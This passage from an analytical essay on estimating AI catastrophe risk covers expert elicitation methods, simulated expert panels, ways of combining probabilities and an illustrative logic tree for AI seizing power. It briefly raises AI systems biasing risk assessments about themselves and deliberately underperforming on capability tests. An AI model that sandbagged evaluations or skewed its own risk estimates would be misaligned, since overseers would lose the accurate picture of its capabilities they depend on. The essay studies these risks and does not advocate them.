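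Wallace suspects that people won't be able to build capable planning systems until they understand how such systems come to have goals. If so, premise 3 is less likely once the systems exist, because the knowledge needed to control them should arrive at the same time. Soares expects capability to come well before control. In Carlsmith's model, these two theories appear as 30% and 95% on a question about difficulty, and a user can set the slider anywhere between them without learning that the numbers rest on opposite predictions. If each theory had its own branch and weight, evidence about how well developers understand existing systems would shift weight from one to the other.

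## Quantitative models of specific AI harms: scenario steps estimated by expert panels

Carlsmith's premises are broad, and his reviewers had no agreed measurement to base their probabilities on. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, model narrower harms and tie each step to tests of what AI systems can do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

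The analyst starts with a scenario, defined by an attacker, a target and a type of attack, and estimates the harm it causes each year without AI. The expected yearly loss is

$$L = N \times A \times P \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ the attempts each makes per year, $P$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ the damage from a success. $P$ is usually a product of several steps, each estimated on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. The starting values come mostly from incident reports and case studies. AI can raise any of the four factors, and the effects compound: if each rises by half, the loss rises fivefold.

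To estimate those effects, the analyst picks a benchmark for each factor and selects about five tasks from it, ranging from easy to hard. For each task, experts estimate the factor's value if attackers had full use of an AI system and that task were the hardest it could reliably solve. Their estimates give a curve relating AI capability to risk. When a stronger system appears, the analyst can test it on the benchmarks and read a new estimate off the curve without consulting the experts again.

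### From nine opinions to one distribution

The experts follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a modified Delphi method. Each first works alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the true value lies in that range. They also explain each estimate in writing. The organisers summarise these first answers by their median, so that outliers don't distort the summary, and look for disagreements worth discussing. After the discussion, the experts estimate again, but they don't have to move closer to the group's estimate.

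The final result uses only the second-round answers. The organisers fit a probability distribution to each answer rather than taking the median of the answers. A computer then repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the loss. Using one expert at a time keeps each person's views together, which Froolow's simulation did not do. But the draws for a single expert are independent of one another, so the simulation does not account for doubts that affect several steps at once. If an expert suspects that defences are weaker than they look, for example, several steps should become easier together.

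The result is a linear pool with equal weights, so one very high estimate can dominate the mean, as happened at Livermore. The other experts can question such an estimate during the discussion, but nobody then decides how much weight it deserves.

The distribution also differs from a seismic hazard curve in that it covers uncertainty about the *expected* yearly loss but not the variation from year to year. An attack that costs $1 billion every year and one that costs $100 billion once a century have the same expected loss, but only the second could be a catastrophe. A hazard curve would distinguish them because it gives the frequency of exceeding each level of loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks with extreme tails, and recommend modelling those separately.

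### Nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, give reasons for all 50 sets of estimates, and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

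The human experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the assumed capability of the AI. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, which may explain part of this. Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert's value for attackers with AI was a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same estimate at every level of capability.

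The team also checked whether experts widened their ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. A low correlation may indicate overconfidence, but an outlier with good private evidence would also have reason to give a narrow range.

For seven of the nine scenarios, the models gave a higher expected loss with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. Systems have improved greatly since then, but the estimates also cover an AI that can solve every task in the two benchmarks, for which the expected losses were higher still. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios.

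The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools would get in the attackers' way. But part of the fall came from the shape of their ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the starting ones. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

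with $a$ and $b$ the limits and $m$ the most likely value. Suppose the starting values are 1, 5 and 60, with a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert says that AI raises the most likely value to 6, with limits of 4 and 9, the mean drops to 6.2. The best guess has risen by a fifth, yet the expected value has more than halved. Livermore's mean hazard also fell when its experts narrowed their ranges, but they had been shown what was wrong with the old ones.

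Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their results can be compared directly. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower, and the gap in total risk reached more than a factor of ten. The human distribution was so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of the results, much as Livermore's mean did.

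Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think they can help rank risks. Even a ranking could be wrong, because the simulated experts may underestimate some scenarios more than others.

### Replacing the panel with language models

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels much more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi*. Five agents run on the same language model, but their instructions give them different professional backgrounds. They give estimates and reasons, another agent summarises these anonymously, and the five revise their answers. Fritz had also worked on the cyber models.

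The true probability that a hypothetical attack succeeds is unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on questions with known answers. They took published scores of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and had the panel estimate it from the rest in a single round. The table gives results for panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, in that order. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates after grouping similar predictions.

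| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores | Average error, in points | Error from using the mean of the other scores | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 0.95 | 5.7, 6.1 | 12.3 | 1.6, 2.8 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 0.98 | 4.5, 4.9 | 20.0 | 4.1, 3.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 0.93 | 5.6, 4.9 | 16.7 | 2.6, 2.2 |

The panels estimated the scores well, mostly without relying on memorized results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall the Cybench scores without seeing any other scores, the errors were roughly three to four times as large. Hiding the names of the AI systems and benchmarks removed most of the accuracy, so the panels were using what they knew about the systems. Their ranges were less reliable, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

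These questions resemble the test questions in Cooke's classical model and have the same weakness. Estimating one score from a table of similar scores is much easier than estimating how many criminals a new AI system will attract.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies with human experts. The first, from March 2025, asked how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with AI systems of different abilities. Its two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average, while the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by only 5.0. The second was the ransomware study, where the language models again matched the human probabilities fairly well but not the quantities. These are the final medians for the most capable AI:

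| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Product of the two | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Changing the language model changes the implied number of attacks by a factor of 19. Sonnet 4.5 produced lower estimates of quantities than the human experts, and Opus 4.1 produced far higher ones, so no fixed correction would make simulated panels match human ones.

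The third study, from 2019, was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm. For 2300, the two simulated medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Agreement was best near known values and worst in long extrapolations, and estimates of AI catastrophe require long extrapolation.

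One large advantage of simulated panels is that an analyst can rerun them whenever the evidence changes. Repeating the ransomware study cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1, whereas a human panel can need up to a month of part-time work from each expert. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice measurements made after 2018, the GPT-5.1 medians fell by 11% to 28%.

### Five personas are not five experts

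In the ransomware study, agents with different backgrounds but the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round and by 0.5 points after the summary and revision. Agents with the same background but different language models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and still differed by 4.4 after the revision.

We can use these figures to estimate how many independent opinions a panel contains. If the background and the language model are separate sources of variation, five agents on one model are worth about

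$$\frac{4.8^2 + 2.4^2}{4.8^2 + 2.4^2/5} \approx 1.2$$

independent agents in the first round, and about 1.01 after revision. This is a rough calculation based on two language models, and it measures disagreement rather than error. Even so, someone pooling simulated panels should treat all the agents on one language model as a single group, as Wilson and colleagues did with experts who reason alike. Using several language models helps, but they learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes that no comparison between them would reveal.

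A question about the average ransom in the ransomware study shows how a panel of similar agents can go wrong. The background sheet said that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The intended starting point was $550,000, but four of the five agents on each language model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. On Opus 4.1, the fifth agent first estimated $575,000, then cut this to $275,000 after seeing that the others were far lower, explaining that it had been "an outlier on the high side". On GPT-5.1, the fifth agent read the question correctly, kept its estimate and pointed out the likely confusion.

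After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every agent's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. As at Livermore, much of the apparent disagreement came from the wording. The Opus 4.1 panel also shows why an integrator should examine an outlier's reasons before discussion pulls the outlier toward the majority. Taking the median would not have corrected the error, since most of the panel had made the same mistake.

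### What remains unsolved, and how seismologists handle it

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists and the analysis that followed it. Three of its authors, including Malcolm Murray, had also built the cyber models. Few people know both a field such as cybersecurity and how AI changes it, and structured elicitation takes a lot of their time. General forecasters might fill some of the gap, but nobody has shown that they can judge such technical steps.

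Simulated experts would relieve the shortage if analysts could validate them. According to the workshop paper, earlier tests found their estimates plausible and consistent but did not establish that they were accurate. The paper also raises the problem of circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks they are meant to measure. A sufficiently capable AI system might recognise such an assessment and bias its answers. Policymakers may also distrust the results even if they are accurate.

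Seismic hazard studies also need scarce experts, and New Zealand had to draw its evaluators from its own project team and advisory group. But those experts work within a shared structure, so another team can compare the resulting hazard curve with its own. Cybersecurity has part of such a structure in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' aims and methods, and the nine scenarios use it. But analysts have not agreed on how to combine the steps into a calculation, and Jackson and colleagues warn that two groups using different structures for the same scenario would struggle to compare their results.

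The cyber models also don't include rival structures. All nine human experts supplied numbers for the same chain of steps, which leaves out how defenders might use AI in response. Murray and colleagues justify this omission by saying they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. They may be right, but a logic tree would include that assumption as one branch with a stated weight and add another branch in which defenders keep up. Some of the researchers who wrote the workshop paper have proposed a different kind of model that includes defences, and the paper recommends running several models and comparing them.

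It suggests averaging the models as weather forecasters do, with weights based on past accuracy. Forecasters can check their models every day, but for AI catastrophe somebody would have to judge the weights and defend them, which is the technical integrator's job in the SSHAC process.

The AI studies come closer to seismic practice in their documentation, since they require a written reason for every number. But in the ransomware study, the human experts left 13% of those reasons blank, and the rest averaged 234 characters, about two short sentences. The Opus 4.1 agents' written reasons did not mention the multiplication that had misled them; Lorenz and Fritz found it in the model's intermediate reasoning. Jackson and colleagues propose keeping a register of each model's assumptions and the evidence for them, so that analysts know what to revise when something changes.

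Independent review is more limited than in seismic studies. One specialist reviewed the starting values for each cyber scenario, and the team usually accepted the suggested changes. To test this kind of review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, but he knew that some values might be false. He said only that one probability, which the team had raised from 70% to 90%, felt a little high. A reviewer who checks numbers in a finished model would also find it hard to notice a missing branch. In a seismic study, a participatory peer review panel follows the work from the start and can object before the model's structure is settled.

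Jackson and colleagues want evaluators who don't also sell services to the developers they assess. They suggest checking parts of a model with randomised trials that compare people working with and without AI. Such trials could correct the estimates for individual steps without validating the estimate for the worst outcomes, just as testing a seismic hazard curve at weak shaking doesn't validate it for strong shaking.

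### Why loss of control is harder to model

Murray and colleagues think their method can extend to loss of control, because that too involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. Extending it would be difficult, though. The cyber models estimate how much AI adds to a crime that already happens, so police reports and insurance data can provide a starting value. Loss of control cannot happen without AI, so its starting value is zero, and applying a multiplier would still give zero.

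The benchmarks are also less useful for modeling loss of control than for modeling misuse. They measure what an AI system can do, which is most of what a misuse model needs, because criminals already intend harm. A model of loss of control also needs the probability that the system itself would try to gain power, and Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed widely about a closely related premise. A system with hidden aims might also underperform on purpose when tested. Murray and colleagues point out that if tests miss what systems can do, every model that relies on those tests will underestimate the risk, and that this possibility could matter more than any other input.

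Jackson and colleagues add that loss of control has no historical cases from which to map scenarios, and no equivalent of the ATT&CK catalogue. A panel would therefore have to agree on the steps before it could estimate them. Wallace and Soares would probably not propose the same steps, because they expect opposite relationships between building capable systems and learning to control them.

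## Objections to reporting a single probability

If experts can't agree even on the steps that would lead to a loss of control, perhaps nobody should combine their probabilities. Some critics go further and object to a single probability even from one expert.

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a probability hides how much of a question the expert doesn't understand. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so what Lohn calls the *belief* in a star, the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. At most four faces have one, so what he calls the *plausibility* of a star, 1 minus the evidence against it, is 4/6. Someone going only by the visible faces would put the probability at 1/3.

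Lohn would record an expert's view as three numbers that sum to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$), and ignorance ($I$). Belief is $C$ and plausibility is $C + I$. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with $C/(C+N)$, so 25% could come from an expert who claims to understand the question fully, [0.25, 0.75, 0], or from one who claims to know almost nothing about it, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996].

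On this account, the sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration could have had the same belief in catastrophe:

| | For | Against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

The two groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility and thinks the groups' actual arguments point to different beliefs. The example depends heavily on the conversion formula, which divides ignorance in the same proportion as the evidence, however little evidence there is. If we split the ignorance evenly instead, the sceptics' probability is 25% and the concerned group's is 50%, so the gap shrinks from 250-fold to twofold.

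### Combining two experts without a probability

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. An analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If both experts assign all of the remainder to no catastrophe and leave nothing uncommitted, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying them gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The other 0.29 is conflict, the total from pairing each expert's certainty of catastrophe with the other's certainty of no catastrophe.

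*Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 32%. Lohn also works out what happens if the remainder is ignorance, and if the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and moves the other 70% to ignorance:

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
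|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| | Logarithmic pool | 5.2% | 75% |

Dempster's rule combines estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which may seem odd. When neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, the rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule when everyone starts from 50%. An expert who has moved from 50% to 15% must have found evidence against catastrophe, and a second expert with separate evidence against it strengthens the case. If both had started from 1% instead, they would have found strong evidence for catastrophe, and Bayes' rule would give 81%.

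The calculation also treats the experts as independent sources of evidence, which is wrong if they have read the same papers. Suppose ten experts study the same evidence and each puts the probability of catastrophe at 15%. Dempster's rule gives a combined probability of about 1 in 34 million if each expert assigns the other 85% to no catastrophe, and a belief in catastrophe of 80% if each leaves the 85% unassigned. Neither result makes sense, because nine of the ten experts have added no new evidence. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which would keep the combined estimate at 15%. Most AI experts rely on much the same public evidence, so Dempster's and Yager's rules will seldom be suitable for combining their estimates.

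Lohn recommends the logarithmic pool partly for its external Bayesianity, but describes this as meaning that the order in which an analyst combines the experts doesn't matter. *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity* (Wagner, 2010) uses the term in its standard sense, which is that pooling and then updating gives the same result as updating and then pooling. The order of the experts can still change the result of logarithmic pooling. For example, if an analyst pools experts A and B equally, and then pools the result equally with C, C gets half the total weight.

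There are many more rules to choose from, and *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) surveys a number of them. Some give very poor results when experts disagree sharply. The following example adapts Lotfi Zadeh's well-known criticism of Dempster's rule to AI. One expert gives 99% to a harmless future and 1% to a disaster that humanity survives. Another gives 99% to extinction and 1% to the same survivable disaster. Dempster's rule makes the survivable disaster certain, because it is the only outcome that both experts consider possible. Lohn accepts that the rules can produce strange and varied results.

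Lohn's questions are more useful than the rules. Asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side takes little effort, and would distinguish a well-informed estimate of 25% from a guess of 25%.

### Too unreliable for policy

Lohn still wants experts to supply numbers, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base policy on them. They see only three ways for a forecaster to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing that has happened closely resembles extinction caused by AI. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate how often very large asteroids hit the Earth because they know how frequency falls with size, and seismologists extrapolate from small earthquakes in much the same way, but there is no comparable law for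 AI. The third is personal judgement, which a policymaker can trust only if the forecaster has a good record.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good track record does not show that their probabilities for rare events are accurate. They imagine one forecaster who knows and reports every true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of the first forecaster scoring better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

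Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which makes the comparison depend much more on luck. We estimate that if they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score, or about 1,000 if every true probability were below 1%. Gross overestimates are even easier to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and the forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens. However, a good record on 300 other rare events wouldn't show that a forecaster understands AI, so the lack of similar cases is the more serious problem.

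Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and under the logarithmic score a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, which encourages unsure forecasters to err upwards. Averaging wouldn't remove a bias that most forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are reasons for underestimation too, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom, which is a defensible political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

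Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for such events are still useful, including for policy, because they make disagreements more specific. In one example, someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that would raise this estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, already ten times the original estimate. Hickman doesn't mention the inconsistency, but it supports the case for numbers, since nobody could have found it if the person had called both events "very unlikely".

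Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that policymakers turn the numbers back into vague impressions anyway. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered 15% an optimistic estimate. But words are no clearer. Morgan reports in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that when the executive committee of a US government science board put numbers on words proposed for cancer guidelines, the members' minimum probabilities for "likely" spanned four orders of magnitude.

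A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay further objected that uncertainty also applies to their own argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but this is also a forecast about AI with no close precedent. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

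Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons not to treat a survey average as a measurement. They don't show that governments can do without estimates, and they themselves ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence so that policymakers can judge them.

### Keeping incompatible models apart

Climate researchers have their own reasons for not combining experts' judgments. Granger Morgan and David Keith, who interviewed climate scientists in the 1990s, later helped write guidance on uncertainty for the US Climate Change Science Program. According to the guidance, a panel of experts isn't like a random sample whose errors cancel out, because one outlier may be right and all the others wrong. If the experts' ranges overlap substantially, the method of combining them makes little difference. If they belong to schools of thought that barely overlap, it is often best to run the analysis separately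 for each school and show the results side by side. Decision-makers can then see whether the disagreement affects their choice. The guidance cites Keith's *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) in support of this approach.

Morgan adds that when experts use very different models, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's view, and that analysts should never feed combined distributions into a non-linear model. Suppose damage rises with the square of warming, and two equally credible experts expect 1°C and 5°C. The average warming of 3°C would cause 9 units of damage, but the average damage is 13 units. An analyst who keeps both temperatures in the combined distribution still gets 13, so with one uncertain quantity the error comes from reducing the distribution to its average. With several quantities, even full distributions can mislead if the analyst mixes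 different experts' estimates, as with Carlsmith's reviewers.

But separating the experts doesn't help if none of them can predict the outcome. Morgan doubts that predictive expertise exists for many questions that depend on how people and societies behave, and how they would respond to dangerous AI is one such question. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander raise the concern that, in safety analysis generally, using several experts and a formal method makes people more confident in the result, whether or not that confidence is justified.

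### Decisions imply weights

Someone who has to act on two incompatible estimates often can't avoid weighting them. Suppose one model gives a 0.1% probability of catastrophe, another gives 25%, and a regulator has promised to act if the probability reaches 5%. The weighted mean reaches 5% when the second model has about 20% of the weight. A regulator who acts is therefore treating the second model as at least 20% likely to be right, and one who waits is treating it as less likely than that.

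The same applies to budgets. Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It is worth buying under both models if it costs less than $1 billion, and under neither if it costs more than $250 billion. In those cases, the side-by-side results are enough to make the decision. Between those prices, the choice depends on the weights given to the models. Refusing to pay $2 billion, for example, implies that the higher model has less than a 0.4% chance of being right, which few people would say openly.

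A regulator could instead prepare for the worst case without estimating its probability. In this example, the regulator would act as if the 25% model were certainly right and pay up to $250 billion. A more pessimistic model would justify paying more, so somebody still has to decide which models are credible enough to include.

The regulator faces a similar choice with belief and plausibility. In Lohn's example, Yager's rule gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%, and the 5% threshold falls between them. If the threshold applies to plausibility, almost any poorly understood danger will exceed it. For example, someone with no evidence either way about an alien landing would have to call it 100% plausible.

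Morgan and Keith's approach leaves the weighting to the decision-maker, which keeps political responsibility clear. But the weights partly depend on technical judgements about the models, which officials are rarely the best people to make. Analysts can propose weights and publish each model's result, so that an official who disagrees with the weights can change them.

### What a full distribution can answer

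The mean of a logic tree is open to most of these objections. With equal weights, the mean of the two models above is 12.6%, which neither model supports. Showing the full distribution deals with Morgan and Keith's main concern, because readers can see both results and the weight on each, and can follow either model from its assumptions to its conclusion. Reporting a fractile instead of the mean would not achieve this, since a fractile is also a single number.

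The CCSP guidance also contains a possible objection to the distribution. It advises against putting probabilities on probabilities in most cases, because a one-off event has no "true" probability to be uncertain about. But it allows them as a way to show how much specific new evidence might change an estimate. The tree's distribution does this, since the estimate would rise from 12.6% to 25% if evidence established that the higher model was right. A regulator can therefore infer from a wide spread that research into the models could change the decision.

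The spread only partly addresses Lohn's concern about ignorance. It covers disagreement between the listed models but not the possibility that all of them are wrong, because the weights must sum to one. An analyst could borrow Lohn's idea of leaving some weight unassigned. If the 0.1% model has 50% of the weight, the 25% model has 30%, and 20% remains unassigned, the probability of catastrophe lies between 7.6% and 27.6%. The width of that range depends on how much the analyst thinks the list leaves out.

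Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to the distribution as much as to the mean. If nobody has good grounds for the 0.1% or the 25%, charting both doesn't provide any. But a documented logic tree gives them the explanation they ask for, and it lets a policymaker reject a particular branch instead of accepting or dismissing the whole estimate.

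## A logic tree for AI catastrophe, worked through

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have conducted or published a plan for a SSHAC study of AI risk. The closest work uses other methods. Beard and colleagues urged researchers on existential risk to use structured expert elicitation more widely, especially the Delphi method. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the methods engineers use to trace accidents in nuclear plants. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through a catalogue of AI systems' capabilities and knowledge, trace how each feature could lead to harm, and place each risk in a band, recording their assumptions as they go. This produces a documented estimate from one framework but doesn't determine how much weight a rival framework should get.

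### A transfer to power grids

The mathematics of seismic hazard has spread more widely beyond seismology than the SSHAC process has. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (Todowede, 2026) applies it to Britain's electricity grid. The grid runs at 50 Hz, and its frequency drops when a power station or a cable from another country suddenly disconnects. At 48.8 Hz, relays start cutting off customers automatically, as happened on 9 August 2019, when about a million lost power.

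In this model, 51 power stations, wind farms and cables take the place of faults. The amount of power lost takes the place of magnitude, and a prediction of how far the frequency will fall takes the place of a ground-motion model. The logic tree has six branching points:

| Question | Alternatives, with weights |
|---|---|
| Which model predicts the fall in frequency? | Simple formula (0.40), detailed simulation (0.60) |
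| How widely do real falls scatter around the prediction? | 0.20 (0.25), 0.296 (0.50), 0.40 (0.25) |
| By what factor should the simple formula's predictions be scaled down? | 0.30 (0.30), 0.37 (0.40), 0.50 (0.30) |
| How do failures arrive over time? | Poisson process (0.70), compound process (0.30) |
| What share of the fast reserve power arrives? | 70% (0.25), 85% (0.50), 95% (0.25) |
| What share of the automatic disconnection works? | 70% (0.25), 85% (0.50), 95% (0.25) |

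These make 324 paths. The mean rate of falls below 49.2 Hz is 0.213 a year and the median is 0.168, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.023 and 1.22.

Todowede then changed one choice at a time, starting from the most heavily weighted path. Changing the scatter affected the rate most, by a factor of 2.9, and changing the prediction model affected it by a factor of 2.4. Changing the scaling factor made no difference, because the starting path uses the simulation, which doesn't need it. Yet Todowede attributes most of the distribution's width to the scaling factor. Varying single choices around one path can miss an influential branch. Field and colleagues avoided this in California by averaging over all the paths that share an alternative.

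Unlike a model of AI catastrophe, this one can be compared with a long record. In about 12 years of second-by-second measurements, the frequency fell below 49.2 Hz once, which is compatible with the model's mean. It fell below 49.5 Hz only twice, or 0.167 times a year, whereas the model's mean is 2.26 and its 5th percentile is 0.52. Grid conditions changed over those 12 years, but the mismatch also appears in the period the model describes, which starts in 2022. The mean implies about nine such falls in four years, and there was one. Todowede acknowledges the mismatch and suggests that the model may be too cautious or may count events differently. The tree gave very little weight to rates as low as the recorded one.

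Todowede, who works for the grid's operator but wrote the paper in a personal capacity, based the weights on available data and used engineering judgement where there were none. The paper describes no team of integrators or review panel. It shows that the calculation works outside geology but doesn't test the SSHAC process there.

### One event and three branching points

The example event for AI is an existential catastrophe, as Rosenberg and colleagues define it, caused before the end of 2100 by AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended. This excludes deliberate misuse, as well as a takeover that leaves billions of people alive and the economy running. A team would have more to work with for this event because the adversarial collaboration recorded both camps' reasons for their views on existential catastrophe. A regulator might prefer a smaller event over a shorter period, such as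 the threshold of a million deaths within five years that Saeri and colleagues used.

Three of the disagreements it documented can serve as branching points. At each one, the concerned camp and the sceptics supply rival models, and each model gives a probability:

| Branching point | Concerned model | Sceptical model |
|---|---|---|
| Pace: AI systems capable of overpowering humanity exist by 2100 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
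| Goals: if so, some of them pursue unintended goals by trying to seize power | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Correction: if so, developers and governments fail to stop them in time | 0.5 | 0.1 |

**All the numbers in this tree are illustrative.** Neither camp gave these component values. We chose them so that the concerned values multiply to 20% and the sceptical values to 0.12%, the figures that *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports for the two groups. They cover AI catastrophe by any route, so they are only stand-ins for the probability of this narrower event.

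Every model gets a weight of 0.5. A real team would have to justify that, but equal weights make for a fair comparison with simple averages, which also count the camps equally. The tree has eight paths, each with a weight of 12.5%:

| Pace | Goals | Correction | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | Concerned | Concerned | 20% |
| Sceptical | Concerned | Concerned | 7.5% |
| Concerned | Concerned | Sceptical | 4.0% |
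| Concerned | Sceptical | Concerned | 1.6% |
| Sceptical | Concerned | Sceptical | 1.5% |
| Sceptical | Sceptical | Concerned | 0.6% |
| Concerned | Sceptical | Sceptical | 0.32% |
| Sceptical | Sceptical | Sceptical | 0.12% |

The mean is 4.5%, the median is 1.6% (halfway between the two middle paths, before rounding), and the 85th percentile is 7.5%. If we ignore the tree and pool the two camps' final numbers, the arithmetic mean is 10.1% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%.

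The tree's mean is less than half the plain average, even though both camps have equal weight and neither has changed its numbers. The difference comes entirely from mixing their models, which puts three-quarters of the weight on combinations that neither camp holds.

The tree's median closely matches the geometric mean of odds because of how the tree is built, so the match isn't evidence for either figure. With two equally weighted models at each branching point, every path has an opposite that takes the other model each time. The probabilities of each such pair multiply to the same number, so 20% times 0.12% equals 4.0% times 0.6%. The median therefore has to fall near the geometric mean of the two extremes. If the weights are unequal, the two figures can differ more.

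### How far the answer moves

Suppose research settled one branching point and left the other two open. The mean would become:

| Branching point | If the concerned model is right | If the sceptical model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 6.5% | 2.4% |
| Goals | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| Correction | 7.4% | 1.5% |

Learning about goals would matter most here, and learning about pace would matter least. Nobody could work that out from 20% and 0.12% alone. But the ranking depends on values we made up, because in a tree that just multiplies, the effect of each point is the ratio of its two values.

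The next table changes one weight at a time, and then changes which models may be combined:

| Version of the tree | Mean | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, models mixed freely | 4.5% | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| Weight of 0.7 on the concerned model of pace | 5.3% | 1.6% | 20% |
| Weight of 0.75 on the concerned model of goals | 6.4% | 4.0% | 20% |
| Equal weights, each camp's models of goals and correction kept together | 7.0% | 3.9% | 20% |
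| Equal weights, each camp's three models kept together | 10.1% | 10.1% | 20% |

A team could defend the extra weight on faster progress by noting that the tournament's superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than its experts did. The change raises the mean by less than a fifth but nearly triples the 85th percentile, which jumps to the highest path's value once that path's weight passes 15%. Here the weight rises from 12.5% to 17.5%. Percentiles are a poor basis for a decision when there are only eight paths, because a small change in weights can move them this much.

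The fourth row separates the timing of AI from the difficulty of controlling it, as Carlsmith does. Keeping all three models together gives exactly the plain average, because the tree then has only two paths, one for each camp.

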